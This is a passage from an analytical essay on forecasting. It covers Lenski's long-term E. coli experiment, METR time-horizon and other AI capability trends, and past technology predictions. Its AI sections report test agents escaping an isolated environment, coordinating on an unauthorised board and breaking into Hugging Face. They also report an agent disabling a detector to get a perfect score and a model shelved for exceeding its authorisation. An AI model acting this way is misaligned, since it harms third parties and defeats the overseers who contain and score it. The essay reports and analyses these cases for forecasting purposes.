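| 1,000,000 | 1.698 | 2.252 |

The curves are only about 4 per cent apart at generation 60,000, and the bacteria would need some 400 years to reach the generation in the last row. Both curves fitted the existing data well, though the power law fitted better. When Wiser and colleagues used only the early data, such as the first 20,000 generations, the power law predicted the later gains accurately, while the hyperbola consistently underestimated them.

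In *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (2015), Lenski, Wiser and colleagues tested both curves on new data from nine of the populations. They ran more than 1,100 competitions because the expected changes were so small. They also replaced the ancestor with a much fitter strain from generation 40,000, because a more even competition can run longer and gives a more precise result.

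| Generations | Gain by the hyperbola | Gain by the power law | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 50,000 | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 to 60,000 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 40,000 to 60,000 | 1.3% | 3.9% | 5.1% |

The hyperbola clearly failed. The power law came much closer, but its error over the full period was marginally significant (p = 0.035). If the curve were exactly right, chance would produce an error at least this large only about 3.5 per cent of the time. The bacteria improved more than the power law predicted, so the error does not support a ceiling on their improvement.

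Only the last 10,000 generations of this test lay beyond the data that Wiser and colleagues had used to fit the curves. The power law's forecast for those generations was about a third too low, although with only nine populations the difference could be due to chance. It still predicted the direction and rough size of the change well, over a period one-fifth as long as the record used to fit it. No finite experiment can show that fitness would rise forever, and undecidability affects questions of this kind, which have no time limit.

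### Whether the result depends on the measure

Kokko objects to measuring fitness as a ratio. If the ancestor's numbers stay the same during a competition, the ratio is undefined because it divides by ln(A₁/A₀), which is zero. Subtracting one logarithm from the other avoids this, but it can rank populations differently. Suppose one evolved population doubles seven times while the ancestor doubles four times, and another doubles four times while the ancestor doubles twice. The second population is fitter by the ratio (2 against 1.75), but the first is fitter by the difference (three extra doublings against two).

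Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, reanalysed the competitions of Wiser and colleagues using two measures of fitness. A slightly altered power law, which has no upper limit, fitted better than the hyperbola, which does, under both measures. The margin was small: with the ratio measure, the power law accounted for 70.1 per cent of the variation and the hyperbola for 68.2 per cent. The two measures also ranked the populations differently at almost every time point. Fink and Manhart constructed a hypothetical case in which fitness levels off by one measure and keeps rising by the other. The conclusion that fitness has no ceiling therefore holds up for these bacteria, but a forecaster who claims that some other system is levelling off needs to say by which measure.

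It is also uncertain why the gains shrink. Wiser and colleagues derived a power law from two effects. Useful mutations that arise in different cells compete, so many are lost, and a given mutation helps less when the cell is already very fit. However, *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) found that a slowing curve alone does little to distinguish such explanations from one another, or even from models in which mutations don't directly affect each other's benefits. People can therefore forecast successfully from a curve without knowing what produces it, but they will then have trouble telling when their forecasts are about to fail.

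### How much repeats

A typical pair of populations differs in fitness by only a few per cent. The genetic agreement is weaker but still striking. Lenski reports that, in the lineages with a normal mutation rate, more than half of the protein-altering mutations fell in just 2 per cent of the protein-coding genes. Yet two populations hardly ever had exactly the same mutation. As with coarse-graining in cellular automata, a summary of the outcome can be forecast even though the details cannot.

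The average across populations is also easier to forecast than the course of any single one. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the fitness gains of the nine populations ranged from 2.5 to 7.6 per cent. The population with the smallest gain had been the least fit at the start, although one would expect it to have the most room to improve. It seems to have evolved into a position where further improvement was difficult. A study of competing yeast strains, *An empirical long-term competition among natural yeast isolates*, likewise found that an early lead is a good but imperfect guide to which strains last.

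Traits that natural selection did not act on in the flasks varied much more. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population of Escherichia coli* (Blount, 2011) describes tests of the bacteria on two other sugars, maltose and lactose, after 2,000 generations. Changes in fitness on these sugars varied a hundred times as much between populations as changes on glucose. But all twelve populations lost the ability to live on a third sugar, ribose.

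### Bacteria that mutate faster

Six of the twelve populations evolved much higher mutation rates, typically because a mutation damaged the machinery that repairs DNA. The rate of the most common kind of mutation rose about a hundredfold. A change in mutation rate is a simple form of self-modification, since it changes the process that produces all later changes.

The higher mutation rate raised fitness only modestly. Three of the nine populations in the 2015 test were of this type, and they were the three fittest at generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000. They gained 5.9 per cent on average over that period, compared with 4.7 per cent for the other six. The groups are very small and the comparison is rough, but a hundred times as many mutations clearly did not bring anything close to a hundred times the improvement. Extra useful mutations compete with each other, and many of the rest are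 harmful. Several of these populations later evolved lower mutation rates again. In Burtsev's model, the change looks more like a faster pace of research than a ratio R above 1, because the bacteria made more attempts but their gains did not compound.

The population with the lowest fitness also had an unusual source of mutations: pieces of mobile DNA that kept inserting themselves into its genes. Lenski and colleagues conjecture that these crude disruptions may have left fewer chances for fine adjustment later. If they are right, a change in how a system modifies itself can hold it back for a very long time.

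### The citrate eaters

The liquid in the flasks has always contained citrate, about twelve molecules for every molecule of glucose. Citrate is a possible food, but *E. coli* can't take it up when oxygen is present, and microbiologists use this inability to help identify the species. Before the experiment, scientists had reported only one spontaneous mutant that could. An observer in 1988 could therefore have listed citrate use as a remote possibility, but could not have predicted when or in which flask it would appear.

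The ability to use citrate appeared in one population after about 31,000 generations. National Geographic's *A New Step In Evolution* reports that Blount searched the frozen samples and first found citrate users at generation 31,500, when they made up 0.5 per cent of the population. They rose to 19 per cent over the next thousand generations and then declined sharply. After generation 33,000, bacteria that used citrate more efficiently became dominant, and the total population grew several-fold. *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype* (Turner, Blount and Lenski, 2015) reports that cells that couldn't use citrate survived alongside them for more than 10,000 generations before dying out.

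Neither fitness curve showed any sign of this. The usual competition test doesn't work properly for citrate users, so Lenski and colleagues left this population out when they tested the curves. They left out two others because the cells no longer formed colonies that could be counted reliably. The power law therefore passed its test on populations in which nothing so disruptive had happened.

### Replaying evolution

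Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, considered two explanations for the long delay. The ability might need one extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or it might have become possible only after earlier mutations. To test these explanations, they thawed bacteria from different points in the population's history and let them evolve again. If the first explanation were correct, bacteria from every point would have the same chance of evolving the ability.

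They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells descended from the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion descended from bacteria of the first 15,000 generations. Later bacteria produced them significantly more often. They concluded that a mutation which made citrate use more likely had arisen by generation 20,000, more than 10,000 generations before anyone could have noticed its effect. (The ancestor may still have had some chance. Finding none in 8.4 trillion cells is compatible with a rate of up to about one in 3 trillion.)

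In the last step, a copying error placed a gene for taking up citrate, normally inactive in the presence of oxygen, next to a stretch of DNA that switched it on. The first citrate users grew poorly on citrate, and extra copies of the new arrangement then improved their growth. By the time the ability appeared, the population had long been divided into three lineages. Blount found cells that could evolve citrate use in all three, though not equally often, which implies that more than one earlier mutation had helped.

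Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment is contingent on maintaining adaptive potential*, add that timing mattered. While large improvements in growth on glucose were still common, a weak citrate user would probably have lost to lineages that had them, so a lineage had to keep its potential to evolve citrate use until that competition eased. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, criticise how others have used the case as evidence about historical accident, but agree that no other population in the experiment has acquired the ability to use citrate in the two decades since.

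An outcome that depends on history can still be predictable. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* points out that biologists use the word "contingency" both for an unlikely event and for one that is quite likely once another event has happened. In the second case, an observer who knows the earlier event can make a good forecast. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reviews many replay experiments and finds that closely related populations tend to evolve in similar ways, and that outcomes repeat less often once populations have diverged.

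In one example, history made the evolution of digital organisms easier to predict. These are small computer programs that copy themselves with random errors and compete with one another. In work by Yedid and Bell (2002) that Blount discusses, organisms with no evolutionary history reached many different well-adapted end states, even in an extremely simple environment, and replays did not repeat them. As the organisms accumulated history, they became more likely to reach particular end states. A forecast made partway through such a process may therefore be better than one made at the start.

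### What carries over to AI

The bacterial results are a reason for AI forecasters to distrust ceilings inferred from slowing progress. The hyperbola was wrong about the next 10,000 generations, even though it was a sensible guess and had closely fitted decades of data. Beyond this lesson, the comparison between bacteria and AI is weaker, because AI development lacks several of the conditions that made the fitness curve smooth.

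The laboratory keeps the temperature, food and daily routine constant, but an AI system in use changes its own surroundings, and people and other systems respond to it. It also has far more unused resources within reach than the one chemical in the flask, so there are more ways a change like the bacteria's new ability to use citrate could happen.

Mutations arise whether or not they would be useful, and each population has had billions of them. The curve is smooth partly because it averages over so many. A self-modifying AI makes far fewer changes and can choose them based on earlier failures, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did. An engineer who wanted bacteria to eat citrate would find the right gene and move it rather than wait for a copying accident. An AI that can do the same with its own code may reach an innovation much sooner, without the long series of preparatory steps that observers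 might otherwise detect.

Natural selection has no foresight and favours whatever reproduces best under present conditions. A bacterium can't accept a temporary loss for an expected later gain, or read a forecast about itself and act differently. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about whether an agent that plans its own changes would keep its goals.

The fitness curve for the bacteria, like the curves used for AI systems, tracks only one quantity. Fitness on glucose rose predictably while performance on other sugars diverged and the bacteria lost the ability to use ribose. Similarly, agents that selected changes based on scores on programming tasks became less likely to refuse harmful requests. A smooth trend in a measured ability, such as the time horizon of AI systems, is therefore poor evidence that unmeasured traits are changing as smoothly.

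The replay method may transfer to AI better than the curve. Developers can save an AI system at any stage, restart it many times from the same point, and count how often it gains a new ability or loses a safeguard. If something happens in one restart out of a thousand, 3,000 restarts have a 95 per cent chance of revealing it. But such a test would almost certainly miss an event as rare as the first use of citrate, because developers can't run an AI trillions of times.

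## What has been observed in AI systems since 2023

Since 2023, AI forecasters have had measurements of AI ability that they can plot against time, and enough time has passed to check some early extrapolations. This record is much more limited than Lenski's, which covers 73,500 generations of bacteria. Forecasters have also seen AI agents do things that the company running them did not expect.

### Measuring ability by the length of a task

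METR, a research group in Berkeley, California, rates AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each AI model six times on every task. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time.

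A two-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works. Models usually finish several times faster than people. A model with that horizon also doesn't have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks close to its horizon, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's curve makes the probability of success p depend on the logarithm of the time t that a person needs, which one can write as

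p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the 50 per cent horizon, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. These values imply a β of about 0.58, a curve so flat that doubling the task length from h lowers the chance of success only from 50 to 40 per cent. If the true success rate at 4 hours 49 minutes were 55 per cent instead of 50, the horizon would be about 40 per cent longer.

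The table gives METR's main results, mostly as Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports them.

| Model | Released | 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
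| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

### Checking an early extrapolation

In March 2025, METR researchers introduced the time horizon, a measure of how long a software task AI systems can complete. Their paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that growth might have sped up since 2024. Later models make it possible to test this trend.

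If a horizon doubles every d days, it grows by a factor of 2^(n/d) in n days. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a horizon of 60 minutes, on 24 February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 followed 346 days later. The table shows the horizon predicted for Claude Opus 4.6 under three doubling times. One is the seven-month trend, which corresponds to 207 days. METR calculated the other two in January 2026, using models released since 2023 (131 days) and since 2024 (89 days).

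| Doubling time | Doublings in 346 days | Predicted horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 1.7 | 3.2 hours |
| 131 days | 2.6 | 6.2 hours |
| 89 days | 3.9 | 15 hours |

METR measured about 12 hours. Of the three rates, only the 207-day one was published before the newer models appeared, and it predicted about a quarter of the measured value. The 89-day rate came closest, but METR had estimated it partly from models released during those same 346 days, so its accuracy mostly reflects a fit to past results. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) did mention that the doubling time might have fallen to four months in 2024, which would have given about 7 hours.

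METR also changed its method in between. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of its 33 models with a larger set of tasks. The doubling time since 2019 stayed close to seven months, at 196 days, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes by the old method and 3 hours 34 minutes by the new one. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and those of earlier models by less.

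The measurement of Opus 4.6 is also very uncertain. METR's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, which corresponds to doubling times between 149 and 57 days. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Even so, the published trend predicted 3.2 hours, which is below the whole interval.

A forecaster who extrapolated the trend in March 2025 would have correctly predicted that the horizon would keep doubling, but underestimated how fast. If it had doubled every 207 days, it would have reached 12 hours in March 2027, thirteen months later than it did.

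The shape of the curve is also somewhat uncertain. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejects a logistic curve, which levels off, because it has seen no slowdown. But it also notes that when a logistic curve is fitted only to its early part, small differences in the data can produce wildly different ceilings. Not seeing a ceiling yet is therefore weak evidence about where growth will end, just as the bacteria's slowing growth was weak evidence that a ceiling was near.

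### When the tasks become too easy

A test can show the limit of a model's ability only if the model fails some of the tasks. By early 2026, the strongest models could do some of METR's hardest tasks. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports a new round of METR's evaluations. METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where a computer could not check the answer. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models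 were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Critics had long complained that METR's tasks were unlike real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that computers score all of the tasks, that none involves other agents, and that few punish mistakes. He also thinks the people METR timed on the tasks were too few and too closely connected to METR. METR acknowledges the limits of the tasks and adds that its human times are probably too long, because the people it hires lack the background knowledge of someone who does the same work every day.

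Figures from inside OpenAI suggest how much this matters. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks on their own:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents thus had a 50 per cent horizon of perhaps two or three hours on this work, although METR had measured 12 hours in February on its own tasks. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

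Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that the well-known charts badly overstate what AI can do at work, and that the gap between the charts and actual performance is widening. He is right that the charts overstate what AI can do, but it is less clear that the gap is widening. In October the agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could handle at a given success rate had more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's original trend. Naam bases his claim about the widening gap on a stricter standard, 80 per cent success, and on the months from June to October, in which he finds much slower growth than the charts predict.

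Doublings of the time horizon may not all represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The growth between GPT-4 and o1 therefore looks less impressive, since most of it fell within the easier range. This doesn't apply to the growth from 1 hour to 12, where Fithian found that difficulty rises almost steadily.

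### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines the results of many benchmarks. Few models have been tested on all of them, so Epoch fits a statistical model to the overlapping results to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each AI model is. On this scale GPT-4 scored 125.8, o1 142.3 and GPT-5 150, while GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 167. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra drew level with Anthropic's Claude Fable, according to *AI #195*, an issue of Zvi's weekly newsletter on AI.

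In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch used data up to December 2025 and found that the best score had been rising by about 15 points a year since April 2024. Extending that rate from GPT-5 gives a forecast of 166 for September 2026, one point below Astra's score. But before April 2024 the rate was about 8 points a year, and extending it that spring would have predicted roughly half the improvement that followed. As with time horizons, the trend was useful until the rate changed, and nothing in the earlier scores indicated when that would happen.

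The index rises along a roughly straight line, whereas time horizons grow exponentially, even though both describe many of the same models. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no available measure can settle whether AI itself is improving exponentially. No existing scale measures ability in equal units, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. A forecaster can still extend either curve to predict a score, but needs a separate argument to say what a system with that score could do.

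Released models may also give a misleading picture of the rate of improvement. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and reported in November that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate includes models that Anthropic had not released. Zvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is much harder to see in public models alone, and that METR's team had not expected it.

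METR attributes most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, but its overall estimate is imprecise. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's reservations: progress on well-defined tasks might be 1.3 to 3 times as fast as before, the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement, and the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't check much of this. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version because it could have helped competitors.

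### Cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tracks how well advanced AI models carry out simulated cyberattacks. In May 2026, it reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the newest models had exceeded the trend set by earlier ones. GPT-5.5, one of the strongest, could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that the institute estimated would take an expert 20 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

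A few results above a trend line can mean that progress has sped up, or that it jumped once and will return to the old rate. Only results from several later models can show which. But in both METR's time horizons and the institute's cyber results, models reached a given level earlier than the trend predicted. People who planned around the published rates in this period would have had less time than they thought.

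These trends helped predict what AI agents would soon be able to do to a computer network, but not whether an agent would attack one without being asked.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing an unreleased model's cybersecurity skills. It had lowered the safeguards that normally make its models refuse such work. The test used about 1,200 agents, and OpenAI expected each to work in isolation inside a closed test environment. Between 11 and 13 July, agents escaped that environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July. OpenAI found out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

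METR investigated the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and published its findings on 26 August. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. Zvi's *AI #179 Part 1*, written soon after the attack, had given the explanation that seemed obvious at the time, that the model had gone to Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

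The two explanations lead to different forecasts. An agent that wants the answers should lose interest once it has them or learns that they aren't there, while one that wants to know how its work will be scored may look wherever it thinks it could find out, and keep looking after it has solved the task. Although investigators had several weeks to study the agents' own messages, METR said only what the motive seemed to be. This fits Bellot and colleagues' result that several internal models can account for the same behaviour.

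METR's finding suggests that the agents were focused mainly on the score. The score also mattered in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, where an agent got a perfect result by disabling a detector. This is a narrower explanation of the attack than instrumental convergence, which could also apply because access to more computers is useful for almost any goal.

A well-informed observer could reasonably have expected another escape, because OpenAI's models had already broken out of closed environments several times, as Zvi points out, and developers knew that systems under test sometimes raise their scores in unintended ways. It would have been much harder to predict that hundreds of agents would organise themselves, or that they would choose that company in that week.

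Gebru and Bender (2026), in *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype*, object to calling the model a runaway. They argue that the incident shows poor security, and that the label shifts responsibility from OpenAI to its product. They are surely right that OpenAI could have prevented the attack with better isolation and closer supervision. But a company needs to isolate a system because it can't predict everything the system will try, so the security failure is hard to separate from the failure of prediction. Their objection does suggest that forecasters may find it easier to judge how carefully a company works than to predict what its agents will do.

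### A model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI had planned to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October 2026. In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the model because it sometimes went beyond what it was authorised to do in internal tests. Zvi, in *AI #188*, also attributes the withdrawal to alignment failures, meaning that the model did not behave as its developers intended.

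Here a prediction about behaviour seems to have worked. The testers needed only a coarse-grained prediction that the model would overstep some limits too often, not which limit it would overstep on a given day. Conditions for making that prediction were good, because they had the finished model, could run it repeatedly, and were testing it only weeks before the planned release. Biologists who thaw a frozen population and let it evolve again have similar advantages.

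OpenAI withheld the model, so nobody will find out how often it would have caused trouble in public use. Faults that tests catch are also easier to count than faults they miss, which may stay unnoticed for a long time. Testing has its own risks too, since the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test.

A test result applies only to the version tested. The UK AI Security Institute found a general way around GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours. OpenAI then said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer reports that the institute could not properly test the final version. By November OpenAI had replaced the shelved model with GPT-6.2 Astra, for which testers had to gather new evidence. Testers would have to gather new evidence continually for a system that modifies itself every day.

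### From a few years to the long run

Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, METR's time horizon doubled about seven and a half times in just under three years. About as many doublings again would bring it to 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. This would happen in November 2027 at a doubling time of 89 days, in the autumn of 2028 at 131 days, and in the spring of 2030 at 207 days. The dates for this one step span more than two years, and they all assume that growth stays exponential. A forecast for 2050 would have to extrapolate through some forty doublings even at the slowest of these rates.

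The record also comes from a period when people directed AI development. OpenAI describes people as still central to its research, and METR found that human researchers remained in control at Anthropic, with AI mostly assisting them. The trends therefore describe companies whose staff decide how much to spend, what to train and what to release. Staff also see these trends and can react to them. After the Hugging Face incident, more than 1,290 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support work on ways to slow the automation of AI research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later called for a voluntary slowdown, which the head of Nvidia and the American president opposed. If such a slowdown happened, the trend would change for reasons that earlier measurements don't reflect. If AI systems took over the decisions instead, forecasters would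 be applying a trend from human-directed development to development directed by AI.

Researchers have no such curve for goals because there is no agreed unit for measuring them. They could usefully count how often successive models exceed their instructions in a fixed set of situations, but the count would reflect the models' abilities as well as their goals. Suppose an older model and a newer one both tend to investigate how people score their work, but only the newer one is skilled enough to get out of its test environment. The count would be higher for the newer model even though their goals were the same, and researchers could not have predicted from the older model's clean record what it would do with more skill.

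## How well technology has been forecast

Measurements of AI ability cover only a few years, so evidence of how forecasts hold up over decades has to come from other technologies. Some people argue that because earlier technologies surprised everyone, the course of AI must be unknowable too. This argument works only if forecasters failed generally, not just in a few memorable cases, and if AI resembles the technologies they failed to predict.

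### Nuclear energy in 1933

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that experiments had proved the hope of releasing the atom's energy to be "moonshine", according to the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933). The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* on 12 September and thought of a way to release that energy the same afternoon.

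Neutrons have no electric charge, so atomic nuclei don't repel them. Szilard realised that if some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could enter two more nuclei and release four, and so on. After 80 doublings there would be about 10²⁴ neutrons, roughly one for every atom in half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard didn't know which element would behave like this, and physicists didn't discover that uranium nuclei can split until the end of 1938. The first test of a working chain reaction took place on 2 December 1942, according to the American Nuclear Society's *80 years ago, Leo Szilard envisioned neutron chain reaction*.

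In fuller accounts of the speech, Rutherford dismissed only the idea that anyone could use atomic energy with the means and knowledge then available. He was right about that, although people often tell the story as one of a great expert whose forecast lasted one day. The missing knowledge was a discovery that nobody had yet made, and Popper argued that nobody can predict discoveries of that kind.

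Some people anticipated nuclear energy. Physicists already knew that nuclei contain a huge amount of energy, but disagreed about whether people could extract it. H. G. Wells had described atomic bombs in a novel published in 1914. Leo Szilard read it the year before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and later recalled that it had not occurred to him that the prophecy might come true. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, recounts that the physicist Enrico Fermi first responded to the idea of a chain reaction with "Nuts!" Fermi then explained that he meant it was a remote possibility, about 10 per cent, and his colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10 per cent is not remote.

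Fermi's estimate of a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear chain reaction was reasonable, and the later success doesn't prove it wrong, since such events should happen one time in ten. A government that had asked several physicists in the 1930s would have learned that a chain reaction was unlikely but possible, which is enough information to plan on.

### Foreseeing the machine but not its uses

Forecasters sometimes expect a technology but have little idea what people will do with it. In 1964 Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer of RAND, an American research institute, published a forecast that a central data store with wide access would be in use for retrieving information between 1971 and 1991. The forecast will probably remind a reader today of the internet, although the internet isn't central, but it describes something like a very large library. Nothing in it suggests that people would use such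 a network to sell old furniture or find a spouse.

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, uses the same forecast to show how hard it is to judge old predictions. The forecast came true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of users.

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, and expertise made little difference to either. The effects depend on what people want as well as on what engineers can build. For example, according to *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), the automated grocery stores that forecasters in the 1960s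 expected had become technically feasible, but people didn't want them.

### Marking whole lists of forecasts

Rutherford's remark is famous because it turned out so badly, while correct predictions of modest advances, such as slightly better steel, are forgotten. Muehlhauser observes that people who think long-range forecasting is possible usually list a few predictions that came true, and people who think it is impossible list a few that failed. Neither list shows how often forecasters are right, because measuring that requires scoring every prediction in a complete set.

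In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published a list of 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the year 2000. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale: "Bingo", "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" and "What?" About 45 per cent of the forecasts had an average rating of "Okay" or better, which counted as accurate. The experts gave high ratings to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and of computers throughout business, and some of their worst to those of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

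Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, argues that Kahn and Wiener had expected to do far better than they did. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their list. For a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, they would have bet at even odds, give or take a factor of five. Odds of five to one in favour correspond to a probability of 83 per cent, so they presumably gave every innovation on the main list a higher probability than that. The book is unclear about how far they meant to predict anything, but on this reading they were extremely overconfident. Overconfidence of this kind is not unusual. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, report that the actual cost and performance of technologies too often fall outside the ranges that experts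 give.

A later study of many more forecasters, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), took predictions for ten or more years ahead from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including United Nations population projections and NASA reports on space technology. Mullins and her colleagues were able to check 435 of these predictions. They counted a forecast as correct if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. For instance, a prediction made in 1990 for 2000 was correct if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. By this rule, 152 forecasts (35 per cent) were correct. The rate was 37 per cent for technology, 41 per cent for population and about 19 per cent for the economy.

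In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) reached a much more encouraging result. They collected 81 predictions about land warfare in 2020 from works of the 1990s, including one novel, and had ten senior US Army scientists assess them. The average score was 0.76 on a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true).

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as correct | Result |
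|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations, predicted in 1967 for 2000 | Average rating of "Okay" or better | about 45% |
| Mullins | 435 predictions on six subjects, 10 or more years ahead | Event fell within 30% of the forecast period around the date | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies, predicted in the 1990s for 2020 | Working system existed anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

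The military forecasters may not have been any better than the others, because Kott and Perconti scored them by a more generous rule. They gave a prediction full marks if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had a tested system, had put one on sale or was using one experimentally. Suppose someone predicted in 1996 that guided mortar rounds would exist in 2020, and a company began selling them in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count the prediction as a success, but Mullins would count it as a failure because the rounds arrived 15 years early and her rule would allow an error of only about seven. Kott and Perconti also left out vague predictions and turned cautious ones, such as "possible if research goes well", into plain assertions that the technology would exist.

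Both military and civilian forecasters did better on information technology than on other technology. In the military set, predictions about sensors, communications, command and cyber warfare scored 0.87 on average, against 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. In Kahn and Wiener's list, about 80 per cent of forecasts about computers and communication were correct, against less than about 50 per cent in other fields. Albright suggests that the forecasters of 1967 could already see computers getting steadily better and cheaper, and only had to assume that this would continue. AI forecasters have a similar advantage when they predict test scores, but lose some of it when they predict what AI will do to factories or hospitals, because those effects also depend on machinery, buildings and people's habits.

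### What a hit rate leaves out

These studies can't fully refute the claim that technology surprises everyone, because they count how many predictions came true but not how many important developments nobody predicted. Someone who correctly forecast better batteries, lighter tents and quieter engines would get a perfect score even if the same period brought an unexpected weapon. This omission matters because an army may lose more by missing a technology than by preparing for one that never arrives. Kott and Perconti call it perhaps the most serious limitation of their study.

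A hit rate is also hard to interpret, because a forecaster can always do well by making easy predictions, such as that the world's population will stay above five billion. Mullins estimates that guessing dates at random would be right 21 per cent of the time, and concludes that every forecasting method in her study beat guessing. But forecasts by experts were right only 17 per cent of the time. She tested only whether each method was clearly worse than guessing, and the lack of clear evidence that experts were worse does not show that they were better. Muehlhauser, for whose organisation Mullins did the study, also finds her model of a random guess unconvincing.

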